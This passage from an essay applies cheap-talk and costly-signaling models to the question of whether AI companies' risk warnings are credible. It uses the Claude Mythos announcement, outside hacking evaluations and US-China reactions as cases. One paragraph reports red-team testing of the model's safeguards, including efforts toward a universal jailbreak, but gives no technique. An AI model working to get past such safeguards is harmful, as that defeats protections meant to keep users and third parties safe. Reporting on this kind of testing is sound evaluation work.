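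Even for minimisers, a shared interest in survival only partly reduces bias. An executive who expects rivals to build the dangerous system anyway gains little safety from a strict rule that binds only his own company, which still bears the compliance costs. Larry Page, if the accounts of his private remarks are right, didn't much mind the idea of AI replacing humanity. Shared survival also doesn't apply to harms that fall on other people, such as the "bad things" that Altman wants the world to accept. It should therefore reduce bias much more in statements about extinction than in statements about cyberattacks or lost jobs.

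#### People are more honest than the model

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran a laboratory version of Crawford and Sobel's game. The speaker saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it, and the listener then picked a whole number from 1 to 9. Listeners earned most by matching the true number, but speakers earned most if the listener picked a number above it by a set amount, which the researchers varied between 0.5 and 4.

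In Cai and Wang's experiment, messages carried less information when speakers' and listeners' interests were further apart, as the theory implies. But they still carried some when speakers wanted listeners to overshoot the true number by 4, where the theory predicts they should carry none. When speakers sent a "5", the true number averaged 3.25, compared with the 5 expected if the message were meaningless, and it was 7 or 9 only 11% of the time. Some speakers always told the truth, and some listeners always believed what they heard. Cai and Wang found no clear sign that players learned to behave as the theory predicts during a session of 31 rounds.

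When speakers sent the message "5", the true number averaged 3.25, so they were exaggerating, but a listener could partly correct for it. It makes sense to treat an AI executive's 25% in roughly the same way, though nobody knows how large the correction should be, whereas Cai and Wang could look up the true numbers. Listeners often get the correction wrong. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, cite earlier experiments in which people gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they discounted information too strongly.

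The finding probably applies better to some speakers than to others. The laboratory subjects played for points against strangers, without lawyers or press officers. Hubinger replying to a former colleague's post is fairly close to that situation. A chief executive giving a prepared interview before a stock market listing is much further from it. People who speak for a living have also had more practice than the subjects, who played 31 rounds.

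#### Speakers who lean in opposite directions

A lawmaker can also listen to more than one person. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, studies a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting both always helps her if they are biased in opposite directions, but she gains nothing from the second if both are biased the same way.

Adding a second speaker with the opposite bias to the executive example shows how much hearing from both sides helps. Suppose an inflator and a minimiser, each with a bias of 0.1, both know θ and speak at the same time. The inflator now says "low" only when θ is below 0.2, and the minimiser says "high" only when it is above 0.8. The lawmaker picks 0.1 if both say "low", 0.9 if both say "high", and 0.5 if the inflator says "high" and the minimiser says "low". An inflator who knows that θ is 0.2 wants a rule of 0.3, which is halfway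 between 0.1 and 0.5, so he is indifferent between the two and the cutoff holds. The lawmaker's expected squared error is about 0.019, compared with 0.031 when she hears from only one of them.

This supports looking for points on which opponents agree. If Anthropic and Sacks both accept that the most advanced models need some extra rules, their agreement is better evidence for those rules than a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI would be. But in the example, the two speakers agree only 40% of the time. The rest of the time, as in most of the public argument about AI, the inflator warns and the minimiser dismisses, so the lawmaker knows only that the answer is between 0.2 and 0.8.

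The example also requires both speakers to know θ, and no one in the AI dispute does. The heads of frontier developers know test results that Sacks and Trump may never have seen. When a well-informed speaker exaggerates the risk and a poorly informed one downplays it, the lawmaker learns less from their disagreement and can't treat the midpoint of their claims as an estimate.

Lawmakers can learn more if a policy has several parts. As Wolitzky explains, Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two biased experts can together reveal everything if the decision has at least two dimensions and their biases point in different directions. The lawmaker asks each expert only about the part in which that expert has no stake. Suppose a company wants excessive restrictions on open models but doesn't care about chip exports, while a chipmaker wants loose export rules but has no stake in open models. The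 lawmaker should ask the company about exports and the chipmaker about open models.

Real AI companies rarely have such simple interests, and Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi found that the method can fail when some combinations of policies are impossible. If a regulator can enforce only one strict rule, for example, the company has a reason to play down the need for export controls so that the regulator will restrict open models instead.

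#### Comparisons and detailed advice

A speaker who wants as much alarm as possible may be credible about which of two dangers is worse, but can't credibly say how large either one is. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who has two products and only wants to make a sale, and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller gains nothing by recommending the worse product, so the customer can believe the recommendation, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

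By the same reasoning, an AI company that wants to sound powerful has no obvious reason to lie about whether its models are more dangerous in biology or in hacking. This reasoning no longer holds if the company prefers one answer, for example because it sells a product that defends against hackers. Wolitzky also questions how robust such outcomes are, because even a slight preference between the answers could determine what the speaker says.

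Advice that carries no penalty if false can still be very informative when the listener faces many options and doesn't understand their effects. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) shows that such cases have an efficient equilibrium, unlike those in Crawford and Sobel's model. But in that equilibrium, the outcome is exactly what the expert would have chosen with full authority to decide. A lawmaker who has no idea what a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations would do may be right to accept a company's draft bill and still end up with the rule the company wanted.

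## How regulators, investors and rivals read the same warning

Investors, competitors and foreign governments also hear what an executive tells a lawmaker in public. An executive who would mislead any one of these listeners in private may have too much to lose by doing so in front of them all. But an executive who would tell a regulator the truth in private may say nothing useful when investors are listening.

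### One statement, two listeners

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when each of these happens. In their model, a speaker knows which of two states the world is in, and two listeners don't. Each listener chooses between two actions, wants her action to fit the true state, and doesn't care what the other listener does. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each listener's action. As in the model with a single listener, talking doesn't itself change the speaker's payoff, and nobody can check what he says.

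Suppose an AI company knows whether the danger from its new model is grave or slight. A regulator will pass strict rules if she believes the danger is grave, and light rules otherwise. An investor thinks a dangerous model must be powerful, so he will pay more for shares if he hears the danger is grave. The company wants light rules and a high share price whatever the truth is.

Suppose strict rules cost the company $2 million if the danger is grave, because it would do much of the safety work anyway, and $3 million if the danger is slight. A high share price is worth $3 million if the model really is powerful, but only $2 million if it isn't, because the investor will eventually find out. This is what the company gains, in millions of dollars, if its listeners believe the truth instead of a lie:

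| True danger | Truth to the regulator | Truth to the investor | Truth to both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Slight | +3 | −2 | +1 |

In private, the company would always tell the regulator that the danger is "slight" and the investor that it is "grave", so both should ignore what it says. In public, it has to tell them the same thing. Falsely saying "slight" would save $2 million on rules but lose $3 million on shares, while falsely saying "grave" would gain $2 million from the investor but cost $3 million in rules. Either lie would lose the company $1 million overall, so both listeners can believe its public statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants low wage demands from its union and a high bond rating.

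Now suppose the investor worries about lawsuits and bans, so he pays $3 million less for a company whose model he thinks is dangerous. Suppose also that it is worth $1 million to the company for the regulator to get the rules right, perhaps because unsafe AI could harm its executives too.

| True danger | Truth to the regulator | Truth to the investor | Truth to both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
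| Grave | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Slight | +1 | +3 | +4 |

This company is honest with the regulator in private. In public it calls the danger "slight" even when it is grave, because the lie gains it $3 million with the investor and costs it only $1 million with the regulator. The regulator knows this, so she learns nothing from the public statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and compare it to a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the candidate will read it.

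In both examples, honest public talk is possible only if neither number in the last column is negative. So a company that would be honest with each listener separately would also be honest with both together. This result depends on having only two states. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) describes cases with three types of speaker in which private talk works and public talk doesn't. Laboratory experiments in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov) gave clear evidence that adding an audience changes the communication between a speaker and a listener.

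If Serazio is right that danger sells, a public warning deserves more belief than a private pitch to investors, because the company also risks bringing strict rules on itself. But this works only if the regulator might act. If everyone knows she will do nothing, the company has nothing to gain or lose from her response, and it will say "grave" to please the investor whatever the truth is. If danger instead frightens investors away, a lawmaker would learn more by questioning executives in a closed session, as Coxon's account of them would suggest.

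The company may also prefer to stay vague with everyone. In the first example, suppose that without any information the regulator would pass light rules and the investor would pay the high price. By staying vague, the company gets both and ends up $2 million better off than if it were honest, whether the danger is grave or slight. So a company can have good reason not to make a plain public statement even when people would believe it.

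### Claude Mythos Preview

Hacking ability is much easier to test than the chance of extinction, so a warning about hacking shows more clearly how different audiences react and who turns out to be right. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, for 27 years. Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread and the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

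Project Glasswing gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, so Anthropic stood to earn revenue from the model it was warning about.

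Some people took the warning at face value. The software developer Simon Willison titled his post that day *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

Investors seem to have taken the warning mainly as evidence that the model was capable. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* describes a sharp fall in the shares of many software and security companies two days after the announcement. Investors apparently sold because they thought AI would disrupt these companies' business, whereas someone who expected only a wave of hacking might have bought shares in companies that sell protection against it. An analysis in CRN's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won't 'Reshape Cybersecurity'* attributed much of the fall to Anthropic's statement near the top of the announcement that the model's abilities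 "could reshape cybersecurity".

On 20 April, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic. A day earlier, news broke that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. *Anthropic's Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It's Also a Budget Buster*, published by The Information, includes both items in its briefings. The timing fits the view that the warning was a pitch, but Amazon had already invested $8 billion, and a deal of that size was probably under discussion before 7 April.

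That month Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" on *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast *Core Memory*. He compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then adding "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He also suggested that some people in technology use safety as a reason to keep AI in a few hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

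The joke gets one detail backwards, because Anthropic was offering $100 million of free use. Altman also had an obvious interest in saying this. OpenAI competes for the same customers and had been running its own restricted-access programme for cybersecurity since February. He would probably have called the announcement marketing whether or not the danger was real, so his remark is weak evidence about the model.

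#### The June release

On 9 June, about two months after the warning, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Separate AI systems screen users' requests and redirect those they identify as being about cybersecurity, along with most about biology and chemistry, to an older, weaker model. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity restrictions, for the Glasswing participants. Both versions cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

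Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, wrote that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle" and that its valuation had jumped after the April scare. He described a routine of "Scare, hype, release" that went back to 2019, when OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathized with people who consistently call Anthropic's warnings scaremongering for marketing, although it found Fable very impressive.

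Two days before the release, the technology writer Om Malik made a subtler complaint in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026). He called the restricted launch "controlled revelation", meaning that a speaker's choice of what to reveal can mislead people even when every statement is defensible. Malik thinks that when Amodei admits the danger, he seems to be the honest one, so people stop checking what he says.

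Anthropic's June release was more consistent with its April announcement than the charge of reversal suggests. A photo caption in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, says that Anthropic "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release". But the April announcement had also said that the company eventually aimed to let users deploy such models at scale, once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. The public version released in June had those safeguards. Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), reflected the difference.

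Two months is still quick, and Anthropic itself decided that the safeguards were good enough. It reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a way to get past the safeguards on almost any request. It also disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. A company could have released the model on this evidence whether it sincerely feared misuse or had wanted publicity in April and sales in June.

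On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

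Losing its two best models for almost three weeks was presumably expensive for Anthropic. There is no evidence that the April warning caused the controls, but telling governments that a model hacks better than nearly all humans makes such a reaction more likely. That risk, shown in the regulator's column of the first table, gives Anthropic some reason not to exaggerate to investors in future, though the company may not have expected the loss when it made the announcement.

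#### What outside tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

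The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete a second attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first attack in three of ten attempts.

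*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gathered the public evidence two days after the June release. It separates exploit development, which means working out how to use a known flaw to break into a system, from another skill that Anthropic had claimed alongside it. Combining about fifteen tests, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

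The evidence on the other skill, finding flaws, is mixed. In 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools on it, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than those tools.

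Anthropic was right that the model was dangerous in the wrong hands, but may have overstated how much better it was at finding flaws. The fact that the danger was real counts against the idea that the company invented it to sell the product, though a company can also use a true warning as marketing. The tests covered hacking, so they lend little support to Amodei's 25% estimate.

### When a true warning speeds up a rival

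A competitor that believes a warning may conclude that it is falling behind and should hurry. Haotian Ding of Renmin University of China models this reaction in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), using the Mythos announcement as his opening example.

Suppose a laboratory's safety test proves that its system can do something dangerous. The laboratory can publish the proof or stay silent. Publishing helps defenders protect themselves, which makes an accident less likely, but preparing the proof for publication takes resources, and a rival will see it. The rival can't see how advanced the laboratory is, but it knows that dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects, so it reads a warning as a sign of progress. The rival can then keep to its schedule or bring forward its next big investment. Speeding up raises the risk of an accident that would hurt both of them.

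In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories that hold proof are advanced. After a warning, the rival gains 4 by speeding up if the laboratory is advanced and loses 6 if it isn't, so speeding up is worthwhile only if the laboratory is at least 60% likely to be advanced. The laboratory gains 4 by publishing. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3, because it has a valuable lead to protect, and any other laboratory loses 1. The laboratory also loses between 0 and 12 by preparing the report, with every value equally likely.

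If the rival never reacted to warnings, advanced and other laboratories would publish equally often, and 70% of warnings would come from advanced ones. The rival would then want to react. If it always reacted, an advanced laboratory would publish only when its preparation cost was below 1 and any other laboratory when its cost was below 3. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and reacting would be a mistake. The outcome has to be somewhere in between, where the rival speeds up with a probability *x* that leaves it with exactly a 60% chance of chasing an advanced laboratory:

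$$\frac{0.7\,(4-3x)}{0.7\,(4-3x)+0.3\,(4-x)}=0.6\quad\Rightarrow\quad x\approx 0.61$$

At that probability, an advanced laboratory, which has the most to lose, publishes a warning if its cost is below about 2.2, which happens 18% of the time. Any other laboratory publishes if its cost is below about 3.4, which happens 28% of the time. A laboratory with a cost of 3 would therefore warn the public if it had no great lead and stay silent if it did, even though the evidence of danger is the same. Of the warnings published, 61% set off a speed-up.

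Ding then changes the rewards and the ways of reporting:

| | Public warnings only | Larger reward for warning | Confidential channel added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories with proof that report it | 18.2% | 33.3% | 31.3%, about a third of them confidentially |
| Other laboratories with proof that report it | 28.3% | 50.0% | 32.6%, all publicly |
| Public warnings that trigger a speed-up | 60.6% | 100% | 8.3% |
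| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

In the middle column, the value of a warning to the laboratory rises from 4 to 7. More laboratories speak up, but the rival now reacts every time, and accidents become more likely than if nobody had been able to warn at all. Warnings can't have this effect when the laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, because it would then keep quiet whenever the rival's reaction was likely to do more harm than the warning did good. Ding lists publicity among the outside rewards that remove this protection. So if warnings are also good marketing, a laboratory may publish one that makes the world less safe on balance, even if every warning is true.

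A confidential channel lets the laboratory tell defenders without telling the rival. In the example, a confidential report reaches somewhat fewer defenders, so it is worth 3.75 to the laboratory, compared with 4 for a public one. An advanced laboratory that reports confidentially gives up 0.25 but avoids a possible loss of 3 if the rival reacts. If the rival reacted to more than one public warning in twelve (8.3%), every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and public warnings would come only from laboratories that aren't worth chasing. The rival therefore has to keep its reactions at or below that rate. Total reporting goes up, and even public warnings become a little more common.

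Ding's percentages illustrate the logic, but he has no data on how often real companies warn or how rivals respond. He says no one can tell from public records whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published test scores alongside its warning, so OpenAI didn't have to infer the model's progress from the warning. Ding does cite some evidence that rivals respond to news of progress. By OpenAI's own account, it started work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

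Ding also assumes that a laboratory can warn of a danger only if it has proof, so nobody doubts the warning. That roughly fits a list of software flaws that engineers can check, but not "a 10% chance that everyone dies", which anyone can say at any time. A rival would learn less from such a statement about both the danger and the speaker's progress, so Ding's numbers wouldn't apply. He also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If it couldn't, news of the leader's progress would discourage it from speeding up.

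### How calls to slow down sound abroad

Foreign governments are in much the same position as Ding's rival, but they often hear a request along with the warning. When Americans at the leading companies ask everyone to slow down together, a government that is behind has to consider that a joint slowdown could keep it behind. Suppose a Chinese official thinks an American executive is equally likely to sincerely fear AI or to want only to preserve America's lead. If a sincere executive would call for a joint slowdown with probability 0.9, and an insincere one with probability 0.8, hearing the call raises the official's estimate that the executive is sincere from 50% to 53%.

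American companies' statements to Washington make this harder. Anthropic said in its April announcement that the new cyber abilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". In June, it gave Fable safeguards against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, and said that developers in authoritarian countries had tried this with its models on a large scale. A few days later, the US government barred foreigners from the model entirely. A company can coherently want both a joint slowdown and an American lead. But if Chinese officials read both its proposal to slow down together and its promise to American officials to stay ahead, the promise can easily ruin the proposal. The investor in the second table caused the same subversion.

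People who follow American policy from China have plenty of material for a suspicious reading of Anthropic's warnings about AI. An AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described the Washington debate over selling advanced chips to China as shaped by a "binary logic" of keeping American dominance and preventing China from catching up. It also noted an article of 14 May 2026 in which Anthropic called on the United States to slow China's AI development. But the centre was writing about chips and competition, and did not address whether Anthropic's fears about AI are sincere.

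Chinese officials don't seem to have replied publicly to the 2026 warnings. When asked about rivalry with the United States on 5 June, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should not become a domain of confrontation among major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). The commerce ministry took a sharper tone on 27 July, after American officials had threatened sanctions over distillation, calling such threats "a typical form of AI hegemony" (Xinhua, 2026, *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms*). Answering a reporter's question, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was common in both countries.

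The dispute continued into September, when American intelligence agencies repeated the accusation in a joint advisory and Mao rejected it. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the exchange came weeks before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI governance. None of these statements is about extinction, but they show how little trust an American appeal for restraint could draw on that summer.

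Earlier Chinese statements sound more receptive. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), compiled by an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, quotes Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global framework for AI governance "as soon as possible". The collection also includes an official call for humanity to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Such statements are as easy to make as American ones. A country that is behind would also gain from rules that restrain the leader, so a suspicious American official could discount them as self-serving, just as a Chinese official could discount American warnings.

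Each side would learn more from actions, but has had few to observe. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had formally paused anything when they called for coordinated pacing. It also thinks important groups may not engage with the idea until the American or Chinese government treats it as at least a possibility. Each government would also want a way to inspect the other's work before relying on a promise.

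Ding's paper is one of the few Chinese analyses that focus on the Mythos warning. He accepts that the announcement told the public about a real hazard, and doesn't treat it as an American trick. In his analysis, a rival that believes the warning completely still often decides to speed up.

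## What makes an action a credible signal of belief

A government that can't trust a rival's words can watch what the rival does, but an expensive act can mislead as easily as a statement. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. A company might make that offer because it feared a wave of hacking or because it wanted publicity and customers, so an observer can't infer the motive from the size of the offer.

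### When a cost separates believers from the rest

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows what else an observer needs to know. An employer can't see how productive applicants are before hiring them, and all of them will say they are productive. In Spence's example, some applicants produce 1 and the others produce 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive applicants *y* in money and effort, and the more productive applicants half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

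Education therefore raises anyone's wage by 1. Less productive applicants skip it if the requirement *y*\* is above 1, and more productive ones get it if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly, even though education teaches them nothing useful in this example. Everyone meets a requirement of 0.5, and nobody meets a requirement of 3. The sorting works only because education is cheaper for the more productive applicants. If it cost everyone the same, they would all make the same choice, however expensive it was.

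A costly signal of belief is likewise an act that is worthwhile for someone who holds the belief but not for someone who doesn't. Suppose that delaying a new model costs a company $2 billion, that a catastrophe would cost it $100 billion, and that the delay cuts the risk by a tenth. A company that thinks the risk is 10% values the extra safety at 0.1 × 0.1 × $100 billion, or $1 billion. One that thinks the risk is 0.1% values it at $10 million. Both companies also gain something if the public believes they are worried.

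| Company's private belief | Value of the added safety | Result of delaying if being believed is worth $1.5 billion | Result of delaying if being believed is worth $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk | $1 billion | Gains $0.5 billion, so it delays | Gains $1.5 billion, so it delays |
| 0.1% risk | $0.01 billion | Loses $0.49 billion, so it doesn't delay | Gains $0.51 billion, so it delays |

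When being believed is worth $1.5 billion, the outcome is separating: only the worried company delays, and anyone who sees the delay can infer the belief. At $2.5 billion, perhaps because a regulatory moat or extra sales would follow, the outcome is pooling. Both companies delay, and the act reveals nothing. If *C* is the cost of the act, *R* the reward for being believed and *v* the value that each company puts on the added safety, the act separates them when

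$$C-v_{\text{believer}}<R<C-v_{\text{non-believer}}$$

In this example, that means a reward between $1 billion and $1.99 billion. Below $1 billion, neither company delays. A company that sincerely believes the risk is 10% may therefore still release on schedule, because it counts only its own losses and the delay costs it twice what the safety is worth to it. Critics are wrong to treat every release as proof of hypocrisy.

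When the reward for being believed grows, a company that is worried about the risk can sometimes still prove it by taking a costlier action. If doubling the length of a delay doubles both its cost and the risk it removes, the longer delay costs $4 billion and is worth $2 billion in safety to the worried company. If being believed is worth $2.5 billion, that company still gains $0.5 billion overall, while the unworried one would lose $1.48 billion. When cynicism raises the reward for being believed, the worried company therefore has to spend twice as much on a delay twice as long to prove what the shorter delay would have proved with a smaller reward.

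The reward for being believed may also differ between a cynical company and a sincere one. A cynical company might plan to use the trust it wins to get ahead while its rivals slow down, which could make being believed worth $2.5 billion to it but only $0.5 billion to a sincere company. Then only the cynical company delays, and an observer who takes the delay as a sign of sincerity mistakes it for the sincere one.

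Outsiders rarely know any of these numbers. Suppose they know only that the reward is between zero and $3 billion, with every value equally likely. The worried company then has a 67% chance of delaying, and the unworried one has a 34% chance. A listener who initially saw a 50% chance that the company was worried should raise that to 66% after seeing a delay. An executive's warning raised it to 60% in the earlier example, so a $2 billion delay can be only slightly more informative than a speech.

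Spence also distinguished signals, which people can change, from "indices" such as age, which they can't. Amodei's 2013 remarks now work much like an index. He could have kept quiet at the time, but now that a stock market listing has made such a record valuable, nobody can go back and create one.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared two ways for a state's leaders to show what they care about. They can sink costs by doing something expensive immediately, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that would embarrass them at home if they broke it. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these differ both in when the signaller bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the signaller does later, and combining these distinctions gives four kinds of cost.

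| Kind | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | AI illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | A company deletes a finished model that cost $1 billion to train |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the company pays only if it breaks its word | It publicly promises to stop training if a model fails a named test |
| Instalment | Later | No | It commits itself to funding outside inspectors at its data centres for five years |
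| Reducible | Now | Yes, it gets money back if it keeps its word | It places $1 billion with a third party, which returns the money if the company waits for the inspectors' approval |

Real actions usually combine several of these costs. Quek gives the example of a nuclear base in an allied country, where building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an instalment cost.

A tied-hands promise is harder to interpret when it applies only if a danger appears, because it may come from a company that takes the danger seriously or from one that never expects to have to stop. Suppose a company promises to stop if its model fails a test for the danger, and stopping would cost $10 billion. If it thinks the model has a 50% chance of failing, it expects the promise to cost $5 billion. If it thinks the chance is 1%, it expects the promise to cost only $100 million. The promise is therefore cheaper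 for a company that isn't worried, unless the worried company would want to stop after a failed test anyway.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the same four kinds to governments. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they don't attack pre-emptively. Sunk and instalment costs are weak signals here. Aggressive and restrained governments both want to avoid being attacked, but an aggressive one gains more from avoiding it because it can dominate its rivals later. It would therefore accept any cost that a restrained government would accept, like the cynical company in the $2.5 billion example.

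Tying hands could work in principle, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeded everything the country could gain by breaking it. A state with overwhelming power may not care much about its reputation. Patell and Guest find reducible costs, such as assets in escrow, more promising because they don't rely on anyone's disapproval, although the sums might have to be enormous. They also point out that intentions change, because new people take office and power can alter those who already hold it. Likewise, a chief executive may sincerely intend to stop, but the company's board can appoint someone else.

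They are less pessimistic when the rival is merely uncertain. If Chinese officials are unsure both whether American AI will become so powerful and whether Washington would abuse it, a signal only has to make them somewhat more confident, and several imperfect signals together might do that.

Quek also tested how people react to the four kinds of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over territory. The country incurred a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to send the threat, on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. Participants rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. All four kinds of cost made the threat more believable at a level of 10, but only reducible costs did at a level of 2.

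That is some reason to prefer refundable deposits to grand gestures. But participants knew exactly what each signal cost, and the experiment measured what they believed, which may differ from what they should have believed. A signal can also be informative without being persuasive. In an earlier experiment by Quek, people were more likely to sink costs when they were assigned high resolve, but recipients were as likely to give in without the signal as with it.

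An observer also needs to know that the act happened. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that an AI company's declarations of ethical commitment alone can't show its intentions. She suggests asking how easily someone could send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. Deleting a model does badly on this test because outsiders would have to trust the company that no copy survives.

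### The early delay of Claude

In October 2023, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, applied the four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. It classed public commitments to test models as tied hands, large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, long-term verification and the tracking of AI chips as instalment costs, and investment in models that are easier to interpret as reducible costs. Its case studies covered military AI, governments' promises to develop AI in line with democratic values, and the release of large language models.

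The study defined costly signals as statements or acts that carry a penalty for the sender if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands well but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. The study also didn't need to show that each act was less costly for a sincere sender, so its classification shows how a signal is costly but not whether an insincere company would have done the same.

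The best-known example in CSET's study is Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude. The company had a working version in 2022 but held it back until March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. CSET treated the delay as an instalment cost because Anthropic gave up customers and investment over several months and couldn't recover them later. It contrasted this restraint with the rush that followed ChatGPT. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman reportedly objected to the comparison. Her praise for a competitor was at least not what one would expect from an OpenAI director.

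Amodei has since said that the choice lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. That may well be true, but the delay proves less than this loss suggests, because an action reveals belief through what the actor expected to lose at the time. In mid-2022 almost nobody expected a chatbot to attract 100 million users within about two months, and even OpenAI was surprised when it happened. Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less than the billions the lead turned out to be worth.

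Anthropic could also benefit from looking careful. In April 2022 it had raised $580 million in a funding round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive who was then giving large sums to fund AI safety work. A reputation for caution also helped it hire researchers who had left OpenAI or were thinking about leaving. As a small company, it could also have had practical reasons to wait, such as too few computers to serve the public or a product that wasn't ready.

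On the other hand, most people had never heard of Claude in 2022. A company gains little from being believed when few people see its act, so the act is more likely to reflect what the company wants. In the delay example, a company that expected no such reward would wait only if it put the risk above 20%. Those figures are invented, but the reasoning supports Anthropic's credibility more than that of a company that publicizes its restraint.

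I would put the delay down as moderate evidence that Anthropic's leaders feared a race in 2022.

It is weaker evidence of a belief about extinction, since a company could also want to avoid a race because it fears unreliable products, misuse or bad publicity. The same questions about what the actor expected to lose and gain apply to the larger actions that researchers and companies have taken since 2023.

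### How a sceptic could signal

People who think the danger is small can also back their claims with actions. The obvious way is to accept full liability for any disaster, because the expected cost seems low only to someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely.

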